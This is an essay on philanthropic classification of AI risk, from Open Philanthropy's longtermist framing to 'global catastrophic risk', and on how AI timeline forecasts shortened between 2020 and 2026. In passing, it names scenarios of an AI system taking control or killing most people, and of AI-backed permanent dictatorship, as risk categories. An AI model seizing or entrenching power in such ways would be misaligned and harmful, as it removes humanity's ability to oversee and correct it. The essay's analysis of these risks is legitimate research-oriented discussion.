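# From longtermist cause to global catastrophic risk: how shorter AI timelines changed the classification of AI risk

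## Why AI risk was first treated as a longtermist cause

Open Philanthropy is an American grant-making organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money has come from Cari Tuna, a former journalist, and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and its staff look for the grants that do the most good per dollar in any field. By 2018 this search had led them to malaria charities, cage-free campaigns for hens, criminal justice reform, pandemic preparedness and the risks of advanced AI. There is no agreed unit for comparing the benefit of freeing a hen from its cage with that of slightly reducing the chance of human extinction, but whoever sets the budget still has to decide how much to spend on each cause.

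AI risk here means the danger that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals that nobody intended. For years Open Philanthropy funded work on it from the part of its budget meant for future generations, which it renamed "Global Catastrophic Risks" in 2023. Some of the reasons for putting it there were moral, but many concerned method and how far off the technology looked at the time.

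### The moral terms

Longtermism is the view that protecting the interests of future generations should be a key moral priority. A longtermist might pay for pandemic defences chiefly because human extinction would prevent future generations from existing. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, have in mind effects thousands or even millions of years away, whereas ordinary calls for long-term thinking extend only decades or perhaps a century ahead.

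Strong longtermism is the claim that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend it in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). Their 2019 draft of the paper gives the example of Shivani, a donor with $10,000 to spend on whatever would most improve the world. She can usually rank her options by their effects after the next hundred years, and consider nearer effects only to break ties.

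Near-termism is the older label for giving meant mainly to help people and animals alive now or soon, such as buying bednets so that fewer children die of malaria next year. Many people given the label rejected it.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying most of humanity's potential. A virus that killed everyone would qualify, and so would a worldwide dictatorship that could never fall. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of serious harm to people on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. An example is a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population and then ended.

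Finally, on a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so preventing happy future people from existing is not in itself a loss. For example, a couple who decide against having a child deprive no one, however happy the child would have been. Someone who holds this view can still think extinction is terrible because of the people it kills, but not because it prevents later generations from existing.

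### Dividing money between worldviews

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder and longtime chief executive of Open Philanthropy, called its approach to these disagreements "worldview diversification". In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he described a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These include beliefs about facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty, which are often hard to separate. Two people who both want to help the future may still disagree about where to give because one of them doubts that anyone can predict it.

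Karnofsky began with the case against splitting the money. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at egg-buying companies spared more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar, which Karnofsky converted into roughly one year of hen life for each cent. Someone who values a year of a hen's life as highly as a year of a human's should think the hen campaigns 10,000 times better. Valuing the human year 100 times more would still make the campaigns 100 times better, while someone who gives hens no moral weight should think them worthless. Hardly any weighting makes the two options equally good, so a donor who simply followed a best guess would give everything to one of them.

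Karnofsky countered this by pointing to deep uncertainty about which worldview was best, and to diminishing returns. He guessed that ten times the money in a field such as farm animal welfare or AI risk would achieve only about twice as much. For example, if there are ten worldviews, and the first grant does five units of good under the best one and one unit under each of the others, then spreading ten equal grants evenly does 14 units of good, compared with 10 if they all go to the best one.

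Karnofsky acknowledged that the calculation works only when the worldviews promise broadly similar amounts of good. Longtermists think their opportunities are better by many orders of magnitude, so he also offered an argument that needs no common scale. If people with different values negotiated before any of them knew who would end up rich, they might well agree that the rich one should fund everybody's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. He estimated that the rich party would lose about half of what it could have achieved by its own standards, and that each of the others would gain far more than that. Funding several causes also meant that the organisation would have staff who already knew other fields if it changed its mind, and that it would have a better chance of at least one visible success.

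In 2018 Open Philanthropy turned the idea into a plan, again in a post by Karnofsky. It would divide its capital into buckets, each a share of the budget for a particular worldview or purpose, with its own standard for what counted as a good grant. The main divisions depended on how much weight to give the long-term future and whether animals count. Karnofsky merged the two longtermist combinations because longtermists would try to improve civilisation's odds of a good future whether or not they cared about animals. That left three worldviews: longtermist, human-centred near-termist, and animal-inclusive near-termist.

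Karnofsky objected to putting a probability on each worldview and adding everything up, because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Suppose the unit is an improved human life, and there is a 10% chance that a chicken counts for at least 1% as much as a human. Chickens then carry at least 0.1% of a human's weight, which is enough to direct a lot of money to them. But if the unit is an improved chicken life, even a 10% chance of the human-centred view sends the money to people, because on that view one human is worth an astronomical number of chickens. The credences need not change between the two calculations. Karnofsky found the first method more intuitive but could find no clear principle for choosing it, and he saw the same difficulty in weighing a vast happy future against the welfare of people who will exist anyway.

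Under the plan, at least half of all available capital would go to longtermist buckets and about 10% to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. The funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision. Karnofsky was ready to recommend a majority of the money for longtermist work even though he did not fully hold the longtermist view. He said his own intuitions leaned towards helping people who will exist regardless. But he thought the chance was "easily over 10%" that he would one day conclude that preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times what a count of lives saved today would suggest. He also thought that the opportunities were unusually good and that few other philanthropists were funding them.

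In a 2021 interview, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described the longtermist side of the split as people willing to follow a philosophical argument to its end. The argument is that if creating happy lives is good, a world with more of them is better, and since the future could be enormous, protecting it comes before nearly everything else. She compared the argument to a train to "crazy town" and said the near-termist side gets off early. She said the near-termist side still cares about the future "in a kind of atheoretical commonsensical way". Her example was Target Malaria, which aims to eradicate the disease. The near-termist team funded it partly because people not yet born would never catch malaria.

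In her account, the two teams differed in their style of work at least as much as in their moral theories. The near-termist team wanted to be the best economists they could be, and compared hundreds of possible causes by lives improved per dollar. The longtermist team, who aspired to be the best philosophers, ended up in fields where perhaps ten people worked and there was little to measure.

### A remote danger and a very large future

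AI risk fitted the philosophers' side because transformative AI seemed as if it might be far off, and a catastrophe did not seem highly likely. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a brief 2015 investigation, called it plausible that machines would perform many or all human cognitive tasks "some time this century", but said the date was highly uncertain. The investigation was part of a programme on global catastrophic risks, so the 2023 label was already in use. A year later Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority, in an essay also called *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The essay concerned transformative AI, which Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined roughly as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution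 did. He put the chance of it arriving within twenty years at 10% or more, but thought it quite plausibly more than a century away. His rough impression was that the overall likelihood of a globally catastrophic accident was not high.

Karnofsky defended this odd-sounding basis for a major priority in terms of expected value, the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. He argued that the stakes were so far above those of any US policy issue Open Philanthropy had examined that they more than made up for a 10% chance of relevance. He granted that work on so distant a technology "could easily be futile". The first grants were modest, totalling about $7.5 million by October 2016, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Most of that was a single grant to start a research centre at Berkeley.

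Greaves and MacAskill later set out the arithmetic in its simplest form. They assumed a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would remove 1% of that risk. The spending would therefore lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000, which works out to one in a trillion for each $100. The value of that reduction depends on how many lives are at stake. Their most restricted estimate, 10¹⁴ future lives, corresponds to ten billion people per century for a million years on Earth; their larger estimates allow for the possibility of space settlement or conscious digital minds. The benchmark is bednets, which save a life for about $4,000. The row for people now alive applies the same calculation to a population of eight billion.

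| What the $100 buys | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk reduction, main estimate | 10²⁴ | 1 trillion |
| AI risk reduction, low estimate | 10¹⁸ | 1 million |
| AI risk reduction, restricted estimate | 10¹⁴ | 100 |
| AI risk reduction, people now alive | 8 × 10⁹ | 0.008 |
| Bednets | – | 0.025 |

Even on the restricted estimate, AI work does 4,000 times as much good as bednets when future generations are counted. For people alive today alone, it does about a third as much good as bednets, and probably less, since many of them would die of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. On these inputs, the case for AI work depends entirely on longtermism.

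Greaves and MacAskill wrote that there is no hard quantitative evidence for estimates of this kind. They chose 0.1% as a conservative figure when expert judgement tended to fall between 1% and 10%.

AI also appealed to longtermists because making bad AI outcomes less likely could matter for the far future even if those outcomes did not involve extinction. Greaves and MacAskill conceded in 2019 that the badness of extinction depends on moral assumptions. On person-affecting views it may be modest, and on some versions of those views extinction is no loss at all. They therefore wanted examples in which the future is long and populous but goes badly, and advanced AI provided one. Software can copy itself indefinitely, so an AI system that took control, or a dictator with an AI police force and army, might keep power for as long as civilisation lasted.

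The astronomical figures depend heavily on humanity becoming safe later on, a weakness that isn't specific to AI. David Thorstad, a philosopher and one of the editors of *Essays on Longtermism*, showed this on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre. Suppose that every century carries the same risk *r* of ending humanity, and that centuries grow in value by equal steps, starting from *v* for the present one. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth *fv/r*. If *r* is 20%, removing this century's risk entirely is worth five times the present century, which is a lot but far less than a trillion lives per $100. The higher the risk in every century, the less there is to gain from cutting this century's risk by a given fraction, because a later disaster will probably end humanity anyway. Cotra accepted a version of this point. She and her colleagues did not think the prospect of many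 ordinary generations on Earth was enough reason to put existential risk first; they needed a fair chance that civilisation would reach a stage at which it could protect itself.

The near-termist worldview also ruled AI out less firmly than its classification as a longtermist cause suggests. Open Philanthropy's 2018 post allowed for a near-termist who counts future people up to a cap of perhaps 10 to 100 times the number now alive. With that cap, Greaves and MacAskill's calculation implies that $100 spent on AI safety saves between 0.08 and 0.8 lives, which is better than bednets. Counting only people alive now, but raising the risk from 0.1% to 1%, the bottom of the experts' range, also gives 0.08. AI seems to have stayed a longtermist cause because of the other half of near-termism, the distrust of large conclusions drawn from speculation and the wish for results that somebody could observe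 within about fifty years. A grant to prevent an accident that might be a century away, and probably would not happen, did not meet those standards, however much one valued future people. But Karnofsky noted in a parenthesis in the same post that a big enough reduction in global catastrophic risk could be justified by its benefits to the current generation alone.

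## What makes a cause "longtermist": the motive, the problem or the date of the harm

Karnofsky allowed that benefits to people now alive could justify work on AI risk, so it isn't obvious what made AI risk a "longtermist cause". The phrase has at least three meanings. It can describe the motive of someone who works to prevent extinction mainly for the sake of people who would otherwise never live. It can name a group of problems, chiefly AI, pandemics and nuclear war, that longtermists have often worked on. Or it can describe any cause where the harm is far in the future. In 2016 AI risk fitted all three meanings reasonably well, so there was little reason to distinguish them.

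### Motive and problem

*"Longtermist causes" is a tricky classification*, an August 2023 post by Lizka on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the first two meanings. On one approach, a project in any field is longtermist if its main purpose is to influence the long-term future, or at least if it looks good from a longtermist point of view. On the other, AI safety, biosecurity and the prevention of global conflict are longtermist causes for historical reasons and because longtermists often endorse them. A project in one of these fields keeps the label even if the people running it only hope to protect those alive today.

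The words "or at least" make the first approach slightly ambiguous. A vaccine project might look excellent to a longtermist even if nobody working on it has considered the far future. Here, "motive" means only the reason people have for doing the work. Lizka mentioned another option, classifying projects by where their impact actually falls, but thought it harder to apply.

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is longtermist on both of Lizka's approaches. Faster vaccine development belongs to the usual cluster of causes because it is linked to biosecurity, but most of its supporters needn't care about the distant future. Worry about economic stagnation in the far future has the longtermist motive but falls outside the cluster. Research on whether non-human beings matter morally can be deeply longtermist, yet few people think of it that way. Lizka added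 that both properties come in degrees, so a chart with two axes describes the projects better than two overlapping circles.

Lizka thought the gap between the two approaches was growing. More people had come to see AI and pandemics as urgent, and many of them had no particular interest in the long-term future, but the fields were still labeled longtermist. Lizka used invented characters to show the misunderstandings this causes. Baymax works on far-UVC light, a way of disinfecting air, because a pandemic could come soon, so a critic who tries to talk Baymax out of longtermism is wasting everyone's time. Gascon works on AI safety because he finds his project interesting, but somebody assumes that he cares about the long-term future and puts him in charge of grants meant to improve it. The mistake about Gascon would cost a funder more than the one about Baymax. A reader who worked on pandemic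 preparedness replied to the post that they had felt uncomfortable about having no settled view on longtermism, and were reassured that they didn't need one.

In an interview that Lizka quotes, Karnofsky described a "philosophical longtermism" on which the number of future people more or less settles how to do good. He gave this view only a minority of his "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which moral theories hold seats according to how plausible one finds them. He was working on AI because he thought the risks "imminent and real enough" to compete with other causes even on much less aggressive valuations of the future. He was therefore working on a longtermist problem from a motive that was at most moderately longtermist, although even a less aggressive valuation gives the future some weight.

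### How soon the harm comes

Some of the best-known complaints about the label concern the date of the harm. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), pointed out that AI might kill "you and everyone you know", and not just some descendants in the year 30,000. He thought it odd to begin by asking listeners whether those descendants matter as much as people alive today. Alexander did not object to longtermism as a philosophy, but he doubted that the word helped with people who weren't philosophers, and he preferred to talk about existential risk.

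The journalist Matthew Yglesias went further in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022), an essay in his newsletter, Slow Boring. People worried about AI were claiming a significant chance of human extinction within 20 to 40 years. He wrote that this claim is very controversial, but that adding that we should try hard to prevent extinction doesn't make it more controversial. If someone inspecting a bednet programme discovered a new malaria parasite that would probably wipe out humanity within the lifetime of people now alive, they would urgently need to convince others that the parasite was real. They wouldn't need to convert anyone to the view of charity that led them to look at bednets. Yglesias thought the dispute about AI was similarly about facts, and that presenting it as a dispute about time horizons confused people.

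Matthew van der Merwe and Pablo Stafforini had already answered part of this in *AI takeoff, longtermism vs. existential risk, and probability discounting* (2022), an issue of their newsletter about longtermism. They agreed that Alexander had raised a valid worry, but noted that existential risks are by definition risks to humanity's long-term potential, so someone who switches from "longtermism" to "existential risk" is still talking about the far future. On their account, both terms express the idea that most of what ultimately matters is in the far future. "Existential risk" emphasizes the threats, most of which are near in time, while "longtermism" emphasizes the value under threat, most of which is distant. They suspected that Alexander might have used "existential risk" simply to mean the risk of extinction.

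"The date of the harm" can mean the date of the catastrophe or the date when most of the loss falls. Suppose an AI system kills everyone in 2030. Someone who counts only the eight billion people killed will say that all the harm happens in 2030. A longtermist also counts the lives that would have followed. On the most restricted of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, 10¹⁴ future lives, the people killed in 2030 make up less than 0.01% of the loss, so the longtermist will say that most of it falls after 2030.

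Whether someone is a longtermist therefore doesn't depend on how soon the risk she worries about would arrive. A longtermist can spend all her time on the next five years if she thinks they will determine what happens over the next million, and a near-termist can worry about a disaster sixty years away because today's children will still be alive.

The reason for doing the work can be long-term even when the danger is close, which answers the question in Yglesias's title. He also went too far in suggesting that self-described longtermists working on AI aren't moved by unusual ideas about the long term. MacAskill, replying to Alexander, said that he preferred to promote longtermism because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed. But I think the parasite example still applies to everybody else. A person who has never considered the value of future generations has ample reason to want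 to survive the next 20 to 40 years. Whether that reason is strong enough to put AI ahead of bednets depends on costs as well as on the size of the danger.

### Global catastrophic and existential risks

Alexander's preferred label, "existential risk", and the one Open Philanthropy later adopted, "global catastrophic risk", cover different sets of disasters. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and another that kills everyone. Both wars are global catastrophes. With today's population, the first would leave about 80 million survivors, who might eventually rebuild, so only the second is certain to be an existential catastrophe. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all future generations from existing.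 Someone who counts only present people must think the reverse, since the first war kills 99 times as many people as the second would add.

The border between the labels has also moved, because the definition of a global catastrophic risk has shifted from effects on humanity's long-term trajectory to harm to people. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) applied the term to risks "bad enough to change the very long-term trajectory of humanity". By that definition, a global catastrophic risk was a concern about the far future. The researcher Seth Baum had told the organisation that many people used the term to mean roughly what others meant by existential risk, while some definitions included events such as the Second World War, which did enormous damage but had little effect on humanity's long-run development. In the later Open Philanthropy *Glossary of Terms*, existential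 risks are a subset of global catastrophic risks, and a typical question about a grant is how much it reduces the chance of an event "that endangers billions of people". Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* now describes severe or even irreversible harm to humans on a global scale.

The table applies both labels to five cases, using all three meanings of "longtermist cause" and the current sense of "global catastrophic" rather than the 2014 one. Because a disaster has no motive, the motive column instead records whether someone has to be a longtermist to see a strong reason to act.

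| Test case | Global catastrophic risk? | Existential risk? | Motive: must one be a longtermist? | Problem: in the usual cluster? | Date: is it far off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic that kills half of humanity | Yes | Only if civilisation never recovers | No | Yes | No, it could come in any year |
| AI takeover in 2030 that kills most people | Yes | Yes, with a possible exception for worthwhile successors | No | Yes | No |
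| Stable AI-backed dictatorship that kills few | Yes, if life under it is bad enough | Yes, if it is permanent and bad enough | No, but the far future greatly raises the stakes | Yes | It could start soon, with most of the harm later |
| Mistreatment of digital minds | No, if only harm to humans counts | Only if vast and lasting | No, but one must care about non-humans | At the edge | It could start soon and last for centuries |
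| Slow improvement of values over centuries | No | No | Largely yes | Mostly outside | Yes, most of the benefit is far off |

The pandemic is hard to classify. In a 2015 post, Open Philanthropy considered whether disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people, but not everyone, might also be existential risks. It concluded that civilisation would probably recover, but that nobody could be confident of it. The Black Death may have killed between 17% and 45% of the world's population, but it came before the rapid progress of recent centuries and so had less to disrupt. The 1918 influenza and the two world wars each killed around 5% or less. Humanity therefore has no experience that would justify much confidence about recovering from a larger loss today. Since disasters of this size are far more likely than ones that kill everyone, their total threat to the long-term future might be roughly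 as large, with AI as a possible exception. A longtermist therefore has reason to work on the pandemic even though it probably isn't an existential catastrophe.

An AI takeover may not satisfy every definition. Greaves (2023) argued in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that replacing humans with another kind of being need not be an existential catastrophe from an impartial point of view. The successors might be as intelligent and sentient as humans, and even AI systems with no experiences of their own might create large numbers of other beings with good lives. But for the eight billion people alive now, the takeover in the table is a catastrophe whatever comes afterwards, so the present-focused classification is more secure here than the longtermist one.

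The dictatorship is the opposite case. Greaves counts a permanent world regime as an existential catastrophe if most future people live very badly under it, even if few people die when it takes power. But nobody present at the takeover could be certain that the regime would last. If an existential catastrophe has to actually destroy a large part of the future's value, they could not yet know whether the takeover was one, though reducing the chance of such a takeover still counts as reducing existential risk. The label "global catastrophic" fits less neatly, because billions of people might lose their freedom without their lives being in danger. Whether it applies depends on how much weight one gives to harms other than death.

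Digital minds, if they are possible, would be software systems with experiences of their own. Coefficient Giving's wording covers harm to humans, so it would exclude a world that made billions of these minds suffer while its human inhabitants did well. Such a world could still be an existential catastrophe on Greaves's broader definitions, because the value of humanity's future includes effects on other beings. Van der Merwe and Stafforini called the treatment of defenceless beings, including digital ones, a serious concern for longtermists. But a person might equally worry about digital minds that will exist next year. That worry depends on a view about which beings matter, which longtermism doesn't supply. Lizka made the related point that whether a project focuses on humans is probably at least as important a distinction as whether it is longtermist.

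Slow improvement of values is the only one of the five cases that depends on a longtermist motive, and neither risk label fits it. Alexander gave it as a rare case where longtermists and thoughtful short-termists might disagree. His other example was a project that raises economic growth by 0.01% a year, which would make the world only about 0.3% richer after thirty years but about 10% richer after a thousand. He rarely saw longtermists do such work unless it also had nearer-term effects, because most of them expected AI to end or transform civilisation within the century.

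### What shorter timelines can change

If shorter AI timelines move the forecast date of an AI takeover from 2100 to 2030, many more people now alive can expect to face it, and the cause is no longer remote. A lasting dictatorship would also begin sooner, but most of its victims would still belong to later generations. Shorter timelines have no direct effect on when an engineered pandemic might come.

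Forecasts can change who joins longtermists in working on the problems they took up first, but not the list of those problems, which is a historical fact. When transformative AI looked a century away, working on it was decent evidence of a longtermist motive. It is much weaker evidence once many people expect transformative AI within their own lifetimes, which is why Lizka suggested asking people directly whether they think very powerful AI is coming soon.

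How soon advanced AI arrives does not determine whether future people matter, or how much. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill explained why that question has practical consequences even for people who currently agree about what to do. He was wary of promoting a means instead of the goal behind it. If campaigners tell people to eat less meat for their health, some will switch from beef to chicken, which does not help chickens. Similarly, people who took up AI risk because it might soon kill them could lose interest if progress slowed, whereas a longtermist would look for the next-best way to protect the future. Others might want to build AI faster because they thought the personal benefits of aligned AI far outweighed the danger.

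## How far AI timelines shortened, and what that changes

Published forecasts of advanced AI have moved earlier by decades since 2020, though some are for AI that transforms the world economy and others are for AI that can replace the researchers at an AI company. The second could happen well before the economy changes much.

### From 2052 to 2040

Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on when transformative AI would arrive. In AXRP's podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She estimated a 10% chance of it by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the summary in Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

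Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a model about as capable as a human brain, and when somebody would be able to afford it. She started from an estimate that the brain performs around 10¹⁵ basic operations per second, and allowed ten times as many for an AI system. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, but nobody knew how much more, so she used six estimates. The lowest was 10²⁴ operations, roughly what a brain performs while a child grows up. The highest was 10⁴¹, a guess at what all animal brains computed over the course of evolution. She weighted the six estimates, then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, budgets would grow, and better algorithms would reduce the computation needed.

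In 2022 she revised her own estimates to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 50% by about 2040. Two years earlier, she had called 2040 the earliest median she found plausible. Her estimates changed partly because she lowered her requirements for the AI. She had pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, including scientific research, but now thought automating AI research alone might be enough. If human researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist, AI systems that did the same work ten times as fast would build one in a year.

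Cotra's 2020 forecast turned out to be too slow mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares her assumptions with later data. She came close on spending and chip prices, but she assumed algorithms would get about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the real figure was about 3. The combined effect of all the trends was that effective training computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, or about 140,000-fold over five years instead of 600-fold. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of her model, it gave a date of 2030. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress.

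### The forecasts of 2026

Much of the recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours on software tasks by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The estimate for the new model was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the tests had become too easy.

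*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's next measurements, published in November, with added tasks that would take people far longer. METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, and in the update METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Turning a time horizon into a date for transformative AI therefore requires an assumption about how far success on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

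The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 in which AI takes over its own development during that year. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). The automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates hardly moved in August.

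Timelines then changed a lot in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose, working without human researchers, over the world's best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

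The biggest reason timelines shortened was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of one leading AI company from the inside. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Under even their most aggressive earlier model, the chance of that happening so soon was less than 4%.

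A surprise that large is a good reason to change one's mind, but also to check the measurement. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall figure from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the number that changed the forecast most. Some of the group's simpler methods, such as extending the trend in how much researchers say AI helps them, gave a forecast of mid-2028.

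Other well-informed people have longer timelines. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) features Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median for full automation is 2040. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. An intelligence explosion here means a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, faster and faster, without needing many more chips. Erdil thought the evidence for such a loop was too thin for high confidence. But both agreed that even his probability is high enough for governments to need a serious plan.

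Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the benchmarks themselves. Naam compared METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published on the work AI does inside their own companies, and calculated that extrapolating the chart, at a success rate of 80%, gives tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's data show and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong objection to using the chart to predict dates, but a weaker one to METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated the pace of actual research.

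| When made | Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI, with growth ten times faster | 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052, almost 80% by 2100 |
| 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown |
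| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Intelligence explosion that surpasses all human experts | About 20% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |

The 2052 and 2027 forecasts are for different milestones, so the 25 years between them don't measure how far timelines shortened. A superhuman AI researcher could exist for some time before the world economy doubled in two and a half years. But full automation is at least as demanding as anything Cotra had in mind, and Erdil's median for it is 12 years earlier than Cotra's 2020 median for transformative AI. A fair summary is that a typical informed forecast went from about thirty years away to between one and fifteen.

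Alexander Berger, the chief executive of the funder Coefficient Giving, spent most of his time there on global health and wellbeing, and was at first sceptical that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026), he wrote that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. For several years he had half expected progress to slow down, and each year it hadn't. He now saw fast progress as "the default path rather than an aberration", though he added in a footnote that such reasoning can also drive bubbles.

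### Who would still be alive

According to one popular account, AI risk stopped being a longtermist cause because a catastrophe came to be expected soon enough to threaten people who are already alive. The rough calculation below tests this by applying current death rates, as in the United Nations life tables, to the present ages of the world's population. It estimates how many of today's people would still be alive at the time of a catastrophe that killed everyone. The last column shows how many years of life the catastrophe would take, averaged over everybody alive today, including those who die before it.

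| Years until the catastrophe | Share of today's people still alive | Years of life lost per person alive today |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 40 |
| 15 | 87% | 31 |
| 30 | 70% | 19 |
| 100 | Under 1% | Almost none |

The death toll among people now living rises most when a catastrophe moves from 100 years away to 30. A catastrophe in 100 years would kill hardly any of them, whereas one in 30 years would kill about 5.8 billion. Moving it from 30 years away to five adds about two billion deaths, an increase of a little over a third. Most of these additional victims are old enough that they would otherwise have died before the 30 years were up. The years of life lost roughly double, because someone who is 20 today loses far more by dying at 25 than at 50.

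A doubling matters, but it is small compared with the disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is. Greaves and MacAskill assume 0.1%, and the upper end of the expert range they cite is 100 times higher. The table also leaves out children born between now and the catastrophe. Few near-termists would ignore them, and counting them makes a catastrophe at the more distant dates look worse.

Cotra's 2020 forecast therefore already implied that AI could threaten the lives of most people then living, since nearly 70% of them could expect to be alive in 2052. Using her probabilities for all years, with the same death rates, gives an average person alive in 2020 a roughly even chance of living to see transformative AI. If it had been certain to arrive within five years, that chance would have been about 96%, so even the most extreme shortening of timelines could only about double it.

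The order of events also suggests that if shorter timelines changed how people classified AI risk, they did so mostly by some route other than increasing the number of living people at risk. Alexander already relied on Cotra's 2052 median when he warned readers under about 50 in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. Open Philanthropy renamed its portfolio in 2023, three years before anyone at the AI Futures Project used METR's study to publish a forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027, so the 2026 forecasts can't have caused the renaming. An earlier shift, from Karnofsky's very uncertain dates in 2016 to a median of about thirty years in 2020, may have helped. But he had already allowed for transformative AI within twenty years, so it could already have affected people then alive.

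### What an earlier date does change

Many governments and some funders discount future benefits, which gives more weight to preventing an earlier catastrophe. At 3% a year, a benefit thirty years away keeps 41% of its weight and one five years away keeps 86%. Combined with the survival figures, this makes preventing the earlier catastrophe almost three times as valuable for people alive today. Other events could also make the work useless before the danger arrives. A war might destroy the chip industry, or AI might develop in a way that today's research doesn't apply to. If the chance of something like that is 1% a year, work aimed at a danger thirty years away has about a one in four chance of being wasted, compared with one in twenty for a danger five years away. Including this risk raises the ratio to nearly four.

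Evidence may matter more than any of these multipliers, because the lack of it had bothered near-termists most. Karnofsky's 2016 grants paid for work on systems that nobody could yet examine. Researchers can now test a safety technique on capable systems and find out within weeks whether it works. Berger wrote that by early 2025 better AI had made such experiments easier, so the field lacked money and talent more than promising research directions. Coefficient Giving increased its spending on technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

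Feedback on forecasts is faster too. The 2052 median took about six years to look clearly wrong, but by early March 2026 Cotra already thought her January forecast was too conservative. Some things are still hard to observe, though. METR keeps running out of tasks that are hard enough, and companies redact some of the best evidence about their own progress. An experiment on a present-day model can show that a method worked on that model, which is much more than a funder could have learned in 2016, but it can't show that anyone has made a catastrophe less likely.

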